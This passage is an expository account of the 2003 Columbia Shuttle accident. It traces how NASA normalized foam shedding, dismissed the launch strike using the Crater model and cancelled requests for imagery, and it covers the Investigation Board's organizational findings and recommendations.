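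The engineers' reading of the rules had also shifted. Lee Foster, a senior tank engineer at Marshall, told the hearing that the tank must "release no debris that is harmful to the orbiter," and called this "a very subjective thing." The tank's own rule did not limit the ban to harmful debris. Harwood reports that an Air Force general on the Board asked Foster whether a piece of foam could ever be big enough to damage the Shuttle severely. Foster said yes, and that the engineers always worried about a piece "that would throw us over that maintenance item line." But nobody had established where that line was, and before Columbia's last flight NASA ran no test of what ramp foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

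### Losses nobody noticed

NASA had pictures of the ramp losses on STS-52 and STS-62 but did not spot either until after the Columbia accident, when the Board ordered it to re-examine all its launch images. Nobody had written an anomaly for either loss, so neither came up in a review. STS-52 flew four months after STS-50. If an analyst had noticed the broken ramp on STS-52, managers in late 1992 would have faced two losses from the same part in one year, with vent holes already in use.

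NASA's photographic record of foam loss was incomplete. The best pictures came from cameras in the Orbiter's belly that photographed the tank as it fell away, and before 1986 only Challenger and Columbia carried them. NASA had usable images of the bipod from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights, but from only 14 of Discovery's 30. Five of the seven known ramp losses were on Columbia, and the Board at first suspected that NASA had overlooked a problem peculiar to that Orbiter. It concluded instead that more losses were known on Columbia because people had seen its tanks more often.

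For 41 of the program's 113 flights, NASA had no image good enough to show whether the left ramp had lost foam. If those flights lost ramp foam at the same rate as the others, about four more losses went unseen. A Board briefing that SpaceRef published in 2003 mentioned one possible case, STS-51F, but the final count of seven losses does not include it.

NASA did little with the cases of foam loss it knew about. The Board found that the agency did not adequately analyze trends in foam loss and that its projects had no effective way to share what they learned when they closed anomalies. The Orbiter Project, the External Tank Project and the Integration Office had each closed foam cases for its own reasons, and only someone who compared the closures would have seen that the reasons conflicted or that the vent holes kept failing. The Board also found no series of increasingly worried memos like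 those the booster engineers wrote before Challenger.

In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck produced a risk analysis that might have helped NASA. They estimated the chance of losing an Orbiter through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight and attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris. They also found that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the risk, so NASA could have concentrated on protecting those tiles. NASA wrote to say the work was important but, in the Board's view, never fully used it. The study covered tiles and not RCC, so it would not have directly flagged the danger to Columbia's wing.

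### STS-112 and the missing anomaly

Thirty-three seconds after Atlantis launched on 7 October 2002, ground cameras recorded an object falling from the tank. It hit the ring joining the tank to one of the boosters and left a hole four inches wide and three inches deep in the insulation there. The crew's photographs of the discarded tank showed that a corner of the left bipod ramp was missing.

The Intercenter Photo Working Group recommended classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, the status NASA had given every earlier ramp loss it knew of. The Program Requirements Control Board, chaired by Shuttle Program manager Ron Dittemore, instead assigned the External Tank Project an action to find the root cause and propose a correction by 5 December. The next flight, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. Managers later moved the deadline past the planned landing of STS-107, so the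 Shuttle would fly twice before the project had to explain the foam loss.

James Halsell, who had overseen launch preparations at the Kennedy Space Center, defended the decision at the hearings. He said NASA had already documented and accepted the hazard of falling foam, and nothing about STS-112 invalidated the reasons for accepting it. The tank's engineers had looked for anything they had done differently on that tank and found nothing that would affect later ones. Scott Sparks, another Marshall engineer, said the view at the time was that the foam loss was "a random occurrence of faulty processing."

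Halsell also said there had been no raised concern that foam from that spot would hit the Orbiter. This is hard to reconcile with STS-50, which lost a piece of the ramp and had the program's largest tile gouge. The Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, thought the decision should have been simple, because the heat shield had no backup and anything that hit it ought to count as an In-Flight Anomaly. The piece from STS-112 did miss the heat shield, and managers treated that as a reason for less concern, although nobody could control where the foam went.

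### The case for flying, 31 October 2002

At the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113, Jerry Smelser, the External Tank Project manager, presented two slides to argue that it was safe to fly. The Board calls this rationale "seriously flawed," and most of the claims on the slides fail for different reasons.

Smelser began by claiming that foam loss had "never been a 'Safety of Flight' issue." That was how only part of NASA had classified foam, since the Integration Office had called it an accepted risk ten years earlier. He also claimed that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant foam loss from a ramp. NASA knew of four, so he had apparently left out the STS-112 loss, which he was there to explain. The comparison with more than 100 tanks was worse, because it assumed that every tank nobody had photographed had kept its foam.

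He then claimed that the Orbiter had not suffered "Safety of Flight" damage from foam in 112 flights, though the Shuttle had flown only 111 times by then. Apart from the count, the claim was true as worded, because he mentioned only damage "from loss of foam" and the near burn-through on STS-27R was caused by booster material.

Smelser's slide stated that the method of finishing the ramp had not changed since STS-54, and that the last 60 tanks had no changes in design, process or equipment. Both claims were false, and NASA had changed the ramp's design starting with the 76th tank. Even if the claims had been true, they would have been a reason for concern, because the process that produced the ramp on STS-112 would also have produced the next one.

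The claims about the workforce had the same problem. Smelser noted that the people who finished the ramps all had more than 20 years' experience and that the work involved craftsmanship and validated processes. He included tank 115 among the tanks they had finished, but it had just lost its ramp foam over Florida, which was evidence that experienced workers did not prevent the fault.

The last claims were that the probability of losing ramp foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights" and that the tank was safe, with "no new concerns (and no added risk)." The Board observes that one could equally say the chance of a loss was just as high as before. Halsell also judged the risk against earlier flights when he testified that STS-112 had not moved the foam "up and to the right" on the risk matrix, NASA's grid of hazard likelihood and severity. A manager who asks only whether the next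 flight is riskier than the last can keep approving flights with the same danger.

NASA's head of safety questioned both the rationale and Hazard Report 37 at the meeting. Those present agreed that foam was an accepted risk, and the managers signed the certificate while the External Tank Project was still assigned to find out why the foam had come off. Nobody updated the hazard report or changed the tanks for the next two flights. Linda Ham, a Shuttle manager who attended and would lead the management team for Columbia's flight, called the rationale "lousy" in an e-mail that January. The Board found that neither she nor Dittemore had questioned it at the time. Several managers later called their acceptance of it a serious error.

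### Where the 99 percent came from

NASA's safety office at Headquarters also reported a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area on the next flight. (The Board places this at the review, but the document it cites is dated 7 November, a week later.) The Board doesn't show the arithmetic, but it says the office used the loss rate over 61 flights, going back to the last ramp loss NASA knew of, and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail.

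This calculation is a reconstruction from that description. One loss in 61 flights, with two ramps per flight, is one loss in 122 ramps, or 0.8 percent, so a given ramp has a 99.2 percent chance of staying intact.

Each choice in this calculation lowered the estimated risk. Including the right ramp halved the rate, because no image had ever shown foam missing from it. Starting the count after STS-50 left out three earlier foam losses. Counting flights without pictures as safe lowered the rate further.

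| Basis for the estimate | Losses | Flights or ramps | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ramps, 61 flights (reconstruction) | 1 | 122 | 0.8% |
| Left ramp only, same flights | 1 | 61 | 1.6% |
| All losses NASA knew of, all flights to STS-112 | 4 | 111 | 3.6% |
| The same losses, flights with usable images | 4 | 71 | 5.6% |
| Adding STS-52 and STS-62 | 6 | 71 | 8.5% |
| After Columbia's last flight | 7 | 72 | 9.7% |

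The last row gives the Board's figure of about 10 percent, ten times the reconstructed one. At that rate, the chance of losing ramp foam on at least one of the two flights the managers had allowed was about one in six. NASA could have calculated any of the first four figures on the day of the review, and needed only a closer look at film it already had to calculate the fifth.

These are the odds of foam coming off. The odds of losing a Shuttle were much lower, because most pieces would miss anything vital. But the safety office had also been estimating the odds of shedding, and it was wrong by a factor of ten, even though shedding was the easiest part of the problem to count. STS-113 then launched at night, and nobody got a picture of its ramp.

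### The February 2004 deadline

*Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, describes the budget problems behind the schedule. The Shuttle budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from the program to cover overruns on the International Space Station. By 2001 the Station was over budget and late, and NASA was effectively on probation with the White House and Congress. The main milestone in its plan to win back their confidence was the launch of Node 2, a section that would complete the Station's American core, on 19 February 2004.

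The Board accepts that this was a realistic date when NASA set it. Delays then accumulated, and because Shuttles had to deliver the Station's parts in a fixed order, one late flight held up the next. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to fly ten missions in under 16 months. The plan ended with four Station launches in five months, a faster rate than in 1985, when NASA drew criticism for its pace before Challenger. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date, and the NASA Administrator heard every month how many spare days remained.

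If STS-113 had not launched by early December, the crew waiting on the Station would have stayed in orbit past their 180-day limit, and the Node 2 date would have been missed too. Classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly would have put a formal obstacle in the way of that launch, while assigning an action did not. The Board infers from this that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but employees said there was, and the Board sided with the employees. One worker thought that the schedule probably affected decisions "subconsciously."

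The deadline cannot be the whole explanation, because NASA grounded the entire fleet in the summer of 2002 over cracks in the engines' flowliners, parts of the propellant plumbing. Managers accepted that delay even though it used up most of the schedule's spare days. Flowliner cracks could obviously lead to disaster, while NASA had already closed earlier foam problems by judging them harmless or tolerable. The deadline made it harder to reopen a question that NASA had been settling the same way since 1983.

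By December the two programs had no spare days left. Their managers told the Administrator that Node 2 would most likely launch between 19 March and 19 April, but kept 19 February as the target.

On 9 January 2003, a week before Columbia's last launch, the External Tank Project presented its case for the flight in the three slides of NASA's *STS-107/ET-93 Flight Readiness Review* (2003). One reports that predicted gas pressure in the oxygen tank exceeded its limit, and gives the analysis and formal approval that made this acceptable. It also lists "No Significant Processing Anomalies" and "No Significant Changes." None of the slides mentions foam, and the last certifies the tank as ready to fly once the remaining routine work was complete.

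## Why was the strike on Columbia's last flight judged harmless?

A week before Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, the tank's managers presented their case for flying and did not mention foam. A piece of foam from the left bipod ramp struck the wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff, but nobody noticed that day. Engineers found the strike on launch film the next morning, and NASA then had fifteen days to work out what damage the foam had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reconstructed those days from e-mails, console logs and meeting transcripts. It counted three requests for photographs of the wing and at least eight other occasions when NASA might have discovered the damage.

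### What the film showed

Five camera sites were meant to follow the Shuttle until it was out of view. Two missed the strike, a third lost track of Columbia, a fourth was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained, and the fifth showed only the upper side of the wing. The analysts saw a shower of fragments but none passing over the top of the wing, so they concluded that the foam had hit below the front edge. They had never seen such a large piece hit an Orbiter so late in the ascent.

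Over the weekend, Boeing's analysts estimated that the piece of foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They put its speed at about 750 feet per second (511 miles per hour) and its angle of impact at less than 20 degrees. The Board later called these estimates remarkably accurate. NASA had a good description of the foam within three days, but it did not know exactly where the foam had hit. This mattered because some areas of the underside, such as the seals around the landing gear doors, were much more vulnerable than others.

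Managers had formed an opinion before this analysis began. On Friday afternoon, 17 January, a United Space Alliance manager wrote that RCC was "extremely resilient to impact type damage" and that the piece did not look big enough to be a serious threat. Twenty-five minutes later, according to a log entry, a senior United Space Alliance manager who had just met Ralph Roe, head of the Shuttle Program's vehicle engineering office, reported that the contractors would not work on the problem over the holiday weekend. One reason in the log was an analysis showing that an Orbiter could make one safe re-entry even if something had penetrated a panel. If this was the analysis of survivable holes described earlier, it covered only very small ones.

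Boeing engineers worked through the weekend. United Space Alliance had classed the strike as out-of-family, so NASA engineers joined the contractors' engineers to study it. The rules called for a Tiger Team, but the group became the Debris Assessment Team instead, co-chaired by Pam Madera of United Space Alliance and Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the Thermal Protection System. Managers gave the team no guidance except that they expected its results by 24 January.

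### The Crater model

To estimate the damage, the analysts used Crater, an equation that gives the depth to which a piece of debris will dig into a heat-shield tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, and ρ_P is its density. V is the part of the projectile's speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers fitted the constant 0.0195 to test results, so the equation summarizes experiments and does not derive the damage from the physics of foam and tile.

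Engineers wrote the first version of the Crater model in 1966 to estimate damage from micrometeoroids during the Apollo program, and adapted it for Shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They checked it against tests that dropped ice on tiles in 1978 and fired foam at them in 1979 and 1999. The largest test piece had a volume of three cubic inches, and each test used a single tile rather than a group of tiles as on the Orbiter. NASA mostly used Crater on launch day to judge whether ice on the tank was dangerous. Before Columbia's last flight, it had never used the model for a strike on an Orbiter still in orbit.

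The foam that hit Columbia was far larger than anything in the tests. The Boeing team first assumed a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the largest test piece, and the Board's best estimate was about 400 times. The mismatch was less obvious from the Crater equation's listed limits. The foam's speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were within those limits, but its diameter was six inches and the maximum was two. Crater treats penetration depth as proportional to diameter when shape, density and speed stay the same, but nobody had checked whether that held for a piece this big.

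According to the Board, NASA had not tested larger pieces because nobody believed such debris could hit the Orbiter. But by the 1999 tests, NASA knew of three times that foam had come off the bipod ramp, and the piece lost in 1992 was 26 inches long and had gouged the tiles.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. If that was right, the strike had exposed the aluminum underneath, and the heat of re-entry might burn through it. The team set this result aside for two reasons. Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in the tests, which is why engineers called it "conservative." The equation also left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the outer part.

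Both points were true of small projectiles, but the team had no evidence that either held for a block hundreds of times larger. It used the tests to discount a warning about something the tests had not covered. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Boeing was moving the work from California to Houston at the time, and he did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

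For the RCC panels the team used a similar formula, which engineers had fitted in 1984 to cylinders of ice less than an inch across and under four inches long. By that formula, a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths produced twelve scenarios in which it hit tile and one in which it hit RCC, at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and, without a calculation, raised the limit to 21 degrees, just enough to clear that one scenario. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this step, but nobody did further analysis of RCC, and the team turned to the tiles.

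### Three requests for photographs

Better pictures could have settled much of this. The military had telescopes and other equipment that could photograph a Shuttle in orbit, and some of the older engineers remembered getting such help in the early 1980s. The crew could not see the damaged area because the inner panels of the wing are not visible from an Orbiter's windows. Columbia was also not carrying the robot arm that the crew of STS-27R had used to inspect their tiles.

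| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, chair of the photo group | Wayne Hale, a Shuttle Program manager at Kennedy | Hale called a military representative on 22 January; NASA withdrew the request that morning |
| 21 January | Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager, on behalf of engineers on the team | Lambert Austin, head of Shuttle systems integration at Johnson | Austin asked the military what would be involved; this lapsed along with Hale's request |
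| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, on behalf of the whole team | Paul Shack, a Shuttle engineering manager at Johnson | Shack wrote back the next day that the Orbiter's managers were not asking for outside help |

Rocha had already written to another manager on Sunday, 19 January, to ask whether anyone had requested an inspection by the crew. He never received an answer. Two days later he wrote to Shack that without clearer photographs the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible," and there was no way to narrow them down. He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

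The team sent this request through Rocha's engineering department, partly because the mission's managers had taken no part in the team's work. Such requests normally went through the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support office for a flight in progress, to the Mission Management Team. Managers later treated the request as something engineers would have liked rather than something the mission needed.

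The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet daily but met only five times during the flight. At its meeting on 21 January, the first since Friday, members discussed a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before they got to the foam. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, set the strike aside as a concern for Columbia "because there is not much we can do about it." She wanted to know whether the reasons for flying after STS-112 had been good. She looked them up that morning and sent the e-mail in which she called them "lousy."

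When Ham lost confidence in the argument that foam was safe, she worried about the next flight, STS-114, rather than Columbia. She also had responsibilities for that flight, which was due to launch on 1 March. If the argument was bad, someone would have to produce a better one, or both the flight and the Space Station deadline would slip. She wanted the tank's project manager to be "thinking hard about this now."

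NASA cancelled the requests for military pictures the next morning, Wednesday 22 January. Hale called a military representative at Kennedy without Ham's authorization and asked for planning to begin. Austin then told Ham about the requests. Ham telephoned several managers to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures, and each said he had not asked for any and knew of no requirement. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, whose engineers wanted them. At 8:30 a.m. NASA's liaison officer told the military that the agency had found resources of its own and no longer needed help. The episode lasted less than 90 minutes.

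According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham was against getting pictures of the wing because NASA could do nothing about whatever they showed and the program did not want to spend the resources. She also worried that turning Columbia to expose the wing would interrupt the science experiments. Managers added that earlier pictures had been poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be, and the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out.

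About an hour after the cancellation, Ham asked Austin and Roe whether they could say that no foam from the tank could endanger the Orbiter, because foam has such a low density. Austin's reply that afternoon began with "NO." He wrote that repeated reviews could not rule out a catastrophe from debris, and he named the RCC panels among the most critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom the managers regarded as their expert on tiles, agreed that a large enough piece could destroy an Orbiter if it hit one of 200 to 400 tile locations out of about 23,000, but he expected a gouge and the loss of a couple of tiles. Although the managers now had a written warning that foam could be fatal, they left the cancellation in place.

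There were other chances to get pictures that week and the next, but no pictures were taken. Mike Card, a headquarters safety manager, raised the idea with two colleagues. One had heard that the strike was in-family, and the other, NASA's head of safety, left the decision to the Shuttle's managers. Barbara Conte, a flight controller, offered to pursue the matter through Mission Control, but Rocha declined because he thought the program's managers would still have to agree. Conte took it to a flight director anyway, and he made inquiries and declared it "a dead issue." On 29 January the head of space flight at headquarters accepted a military offer of help, but only at low priority, because the managers had already decided that the strike was not a safety-of-flight issue.

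### A mandatory need

A United Space Alliance manager told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if they were a "mandatory need." She put the question on the agenda for the Debris Assessment Team's meeting that afternoon. When the Board later asked team members what a mandatory need was, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, because nobody could make a reliable prediction about a strike this far outside past experience without knowing where it had landed. They still concluded that they could not meet the requirement. They also took the cancellation as a refusal of their own request, although it was partly a response to a request from Kennedy.

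Under the rule, the engineers had to show that the strike was dangerous before they could get the pictures, but they needed the pictures to show it. In the Board's view, this reversed NASA's usual standard, which required engineers to prove that a flight was safe, and repeated what had happened to the booster engineers on the night before Challenger's launch.

The reversal is easier to understand given that Columbia was already in orbit. Before a launch, an unanswered question can keep the Shuttle on the ground. Columbia would come home on 1 February unless somebody intervened, so leaving a question unanswered did not change the plan. The standard of evidence is harder to defend. The engineers wanted somebody to look at the wing, and a reasonable suspicion should have been enough for that. They were not asking NASA to declare the Orbiter unsafe or abandon the mission.

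Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and warning of "potentially grave hazards." He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, and later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other team members told the Board that they expected ridicule if they spoke up about safety. On Thursday, Boeing's analysts asked Schomburg why they were working so hard if the managers had already decided that the damage was minor. He answered that the analysts were new and would learn from the exercise. The same day, a NASA liaison officer wrote to thank the military for its prompt response and to ask for its help in making sure that future requests came through official channels.

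### How the strike became familiar

United Space Alliance had classed the strike as out-of-family on Friday. By Monday, the Mission Evaluation Room log included a note that the piece seemed similar in size to the one from STS-112. An entry on Tuesday included a comparison with the ramp losses on STS-50 and STS-7. The comparison was fair in terms of the foam's source and rough size, but the STS-112 piece had hit a booster ring, not a wing, and managers did not examine the difference. If anything, two losses from the same ramp in three flights were a reason to think the problem was getting worse.

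The previous autumn's review for STS-113 also shaped the discussion. On Tuesday, Shack reminded Rocha that the tank's managers had told the review that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue, and that others at the meeting had criticized them severely for saying so. The review had settled on "accepted risk" instead, but people remembered that it had cleared the Shuttle to fly. Anyone who now called the strike dangerous would be contradicting NASA's most rigorous review, in which many of the same managers had taken part.

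Schomburg gave the managers the same assurance in conversation. He told Roe, Austin and Ham that any tile damage would be a matter for turnaround maintenance and that they did not need pictures. The Board points out that he was not an expert on RCC, but nobody seems to have distinguished between RCC and tile. The managers dismissed the strike based on a judgment about tiles, which had often survived damage, even though the foam might have hit RCC, which had a quite different record.

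Late Thursday night a flight director e-mailed Columbia's commander, Rick Husband, and his pilot about the strike. He wrote that it was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it. He told them that experts had looked at the film and had no concern about the RCC or the tiles, since the same thing had happened on other flights. The Debris Assessment Team was not due to report until the next morning.

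### From the briefing to the meeting

On Friday, 24 January, the team briefed Don McCormack, the chief manager of the Mission Evaluation Room. The presentation covered five damage scenarios, with a sixth still unfinished, and dealt mainly with the tiles. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than any in its tests. They concluded that their limited analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. Some of them left thinking that the managers had heard only the conclusion.

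NASA's slides made it easier to judge the strike harmless. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the seventh chapter of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the slides were so poorly constructed that they played down the main assumptions and uncertainties. It also found that the headings, layout and bullet sizes on the key slide emphasized what the managers already believed. In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a post on his website, Edward Tufte (2003) directed readers to the Board's discussion of one of the slides, commenting that "Serious analysis requires serious tools." He thought the Board's members had clearly had enough of PowerPoint from NASA.

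The critique of the slide is persuasive, but it can explain only part of what went wrong, because the Mission Management Team never saw the slide. When that team met an hour after the briefing, McCormack summarized the findings aloud, without charts, as the third item of business. Before he began, another manager had reported telling the crew that there were "no concerns."

McCormack did say there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this," including the size of the debris, where it had hit, and the angle. He named Crater as the official tool, but did not mention how far the strike was outside the conditions Crater had been tested on. He also told the meeting that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, and that he saw no issue if the foam had hit RCC, although the team had done hardly any work on that question. Ham asked whether this meant only replacing tiles. When McCormack described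 how much tile might be missing, she asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?" and he said, "Right."

Schomburg then repeated that he did not expect a burn-through. Some people listening by telephone could not hear him, so Ham summarized his view for them and called the strike a turnaround issue like those on other flights. She asked if there were any questions. No one had asked a technical question about the analysis or requested a written report of it. A log entry made shortly afterwards recorded only that there was no safety-of-flight issue and a good chance of tile repairs. The official minutes, which Ham signed, did not mention the strike.

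The engineers' finding changed at each stage. They had said that a weak analysis had failed to show a danger, and the managers recorded that there was no danger. But the managers were not overruling engineers who knew that Columbia was doomed. On Sunday, 26 January, Rocha reported that the last scenario, a gouge 30 inches long near the landing gear door, would not cause a burn-through either. He wrote that there was "no safety of flight" issue, and complained only that Ham had been left with the impression that the work was finished two days earlier. When a manager asked several engineers the next day whether they agreed with the conclusion, all of them did, though most still wanted the pictures.

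Some engineers elsewhere were still worried about the wheels, though none of them considered that Columbia might break up during re-entry. Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires and found it survivable but very serious. He sent his favorable results to a wide group at Johnson and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers. On 28 January he asked a colleague in Houston whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best."

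The Mission Management Team met for the last time on 31 January. The strike came up only in a remark about rushing the crew's film of the tank to Marshall after landing. Columbia began its return the next morning. The controller at the mechanical systems console was among the first people in Mission Control to see signs of a burn-through. According to a log entry from 22 January, someone at the same console had asked for help because its computer could not play the video of the strike.

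### What the foam did to the wing

After the accident, Ron Dittemore, the Shuttle Program manager, still doubted that foam had caused it and told reporters he was comfortable with the program's earlier assessments. *The Accident* (2003), the first part of the Board's report, presents five separate lines of evidence, including the wreckage and Columbia's sensor readings, that point to the same breach in the left wing.

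In findings that Spaceflight Now published, the Board stated that foam from the bipod ramp had critically damaged the front edge of Columbia's left wing. It also judged Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for evaluating debris damage before launch, in orbit or after landing.

The Board also reported that the panels were much more resistant to impact in tests than their specification required. The managers were right that RCC was tough, but they had never tested it against a piece of foam this size.

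### Whether the crew could have been saved

Ham and Schomburg had both said during the flight that nothing could be done about serious damage. The Board asked NASA to check this, assuming that somebody had found the hole early. In the timeline of NASA's study, managers asked for pictures by the third day of the flight, the pictures proved inconclusive, and two days later astronauts went outside and saw the damage. From then on the crew would rest and save supplies. The first supply to run out would be the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air, on about 15 February.

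NASA considered two plans. The first was a repair. Spacewalkers would pack a six-inch hole with titanium and heavy metal tools from the cabin, then hold them in place with a bag of water that would freeze. Columbia would re-enter on a gentler path, and the crew would parachute out before landing. NASA rated this plan "high risk" because it could not tell whether the patch would survive re-entry.

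The other plan was to send Atlantis, which technicians were already preparing for STS-114. Working around the clock, they could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, leaving five days before Columbia's supplies ran out. The weather on those days would have allowed a launch. Four astronauts would have flown Atlantis alongside Columbia, and Columbia's seven would have crossed over in spacesuits, guided by ropes. Mission Control could then have sent the empty Columbia into the Pacific.

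The NASA team called a rescue by Atlantis challenging but feasible. It depended on preparations going without a serious delay, and on managers being willing to launch Atlantis on the same kind of tank, with the same foam ramps. The planners in the study also knew for certain that Columbia's wing had a hole in it, which nobody knew in January. The study does not show that the crew would have lived, but it does show that "nothing could be done" was an assumption, which managers had used to decide against investigating the damage.

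The Board concluded that a rescue was conceivable only if managers had established beyond doubt, before the seventh day of the flight, that the damage might be catastrophic. NASA cancelled its request for military pictures on the seventh day, 22 January. Pictures taken after Hale's call would therefore probably have come too late for Atlantis to attempt a rescue, but Page had asked Hale for pictures on the second day.

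## What did the investigators blame, and did NASA's repairs last?

In August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board named a physical and an organizational cause for the loss of Columbia. The physical cause was that foam from the left bipod ramp had breached the front edge of the left wing. The organizational cause began with the compromises made to win approval for the Shuttle in the early 1970s, and included years of short budgets, schedule pressure, and NASA's habit of treating an experimental vehicle as an operational one. The Board wrote that NASA had come to substitute "reliance on past success" for sound engineering, such as testing to find out why a part did not meet its specification. It also found that dissenters struggled to be heard, nobody managed the Shuttle as a whole, and managers made some decisions through an informal chain of command outside NASA's rules.

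The Board held that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It said many investigators find the part that broke and the person closest to it, then recommend repairing the part and replacing or retraining the person, and everyone mistakenly believes the problem is solved.

The Board also concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional faults behind the Challenger accident. This argument is largely Vaughan's, but much of the evidence comes from outside reviewers who examined NASA's safety system between the two accidents and kept finding the same weaknesses.

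### Why the reforms after 1986 failed

The commission that investigated Challenger had asked for a safety office whose head would report to the NASA Administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and be independent of the programs. NASA created the office in July 1986 and abolished the post of chief engineer in the process. The new head of safety set policy but had no direct authority over the safety staff at the field centers, who still depended on the programs for funding.

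In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the safety offices at NASA's centers got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check, and it recommended central funding. NASA never adopted the recommendation. By 2003 each program was deciding how much safety work to "buy" from a center. The safety staff could not run their own detailed analyses, so they could either endorse the program's engineering or argue against people who had more data.

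At Johnson Space Center, one division chief held four safety roles across the center, the Shuttle Program and Headquarters. He ran a safety review for Headquarters before each launch and also advised the program whose safety work the review covered. The Board observed that NASA expected him to independently assess his own activities. NASA's inspector general had complained in 2001 that his job overlapped with another manager's.

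Budget cuts weakened the system further. In 1996 NASA began handing most Shuttle work to United Space Alliance. NASA's own inspectors moved from checking the work, which the agency called oversight, to reviewing the contractor's processes and figures, which it called insight. The agency cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. In the same year, it reversed a reform made after Challenger by returning control of the Shuttle Program from Headquarters to Johnson. NASA had moved control to Headquarters so that no single center would dominate the program.

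Outsiders noticed the effects before the Columbia accident. In 1999, after several close calls, the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team warned that the program was using previous success to justify accepting more risk. The Board reached nearly the same finding four years later. In 2002 another task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop a flight on its own.

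NASA's records also made old decisions hard to revisit. Its list of critical items covered 5,396 hazards, and 4,222 of them could destroy the Orbiter and kill the crew. More than three-quarters of those 4,222 had waivers, and over a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The problem database recorded a foam strike only if managers had declared it an In-Flight Anomaly, so an engineer searching it for a trend would have seen only some of the strikes. Since 2001 Boeing had been required to analyze hazards only for the Shuttle's subsystems, not for the Shuttle as a whole. This missed hazards like foam, which came off one project's hardware and damaged another's.

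### What the Board recommended

The Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. Several called on NASA to stop the tank from shedding foam, make the Orbiter tougher, and give crews a way to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. The organizational recommendations addressed how NASA had come to accept the foam shedding.

| Recommendation | The fault it was meant to correct |
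|---|---|
| An independent engineering authority owns the technical requirements and alone grants waivers to them | Program managers could set aside a requirement that stood in the way of their own schedule |
| The authority decides what counts as an anomaly | After STS-112, the program itself chose an action over an In-Flight Anomaly |
| It analyzes trends and hazards across the whole Shuttle | Separate offices closed foam cases for reasons that conflicted |
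| It verifies launch readiness for itself | Each review relied on the conclusions of the one below |
| Headquarters funds it, and it has no responsibility for cost or schedule | The people who judged risks also had deadlines to meet |
| The Headquarters safety office directs all Shuttle safety staff and has its own budget | Programs paid the people who checked them |
| The Integration Office covers every part of the Shuttle | It covered everything except the Orbiter |

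The engineering authority matters most. Before each launch, managers had not needed anyone outside the program to waive the ban on foam shedding, because the program could classify the foam on its own. Under the Board's scheme, someone with no stake in the schedule would have had to read the requirement and sign a waiver before the tank could fly without meeting it.

The Board took this idea from organizations it admired. The US Navy's nuclear reactor program keeps technical decisions separate from cost and schedule management and insists on hearing minority opinions. It had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Since 1996 it had taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of Challenger, while the Board found that NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers or managers. The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently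 verifies Air Force rockets before launch. Air Force launches failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches.

These comparisons are suggestive, but neither is a controlled test. The Air Force and its commercial counterparts may have differed in budgets and in the rockets they flew. The Navy had thousands of reactor-years to learn from, while the Shuttles had spent about three years in orbit. Independent engineers could also get used to a fault, as those who worked on the O-rings and the foam did. An independent authority would probably do better mainly because it would have to start from the written requirement each time.

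In *A Look Ahead* (2003), the last part of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked only for a detailed plan for the authority before NASA flew again, since reorganizing would take longer than fixing hardware. The board expected the energy that followed the accident to "inevitably dissipate over time," as it had before. It asked NASA to report to Congress every year and left enforcement to Congress and the White House.

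### The next falling foam

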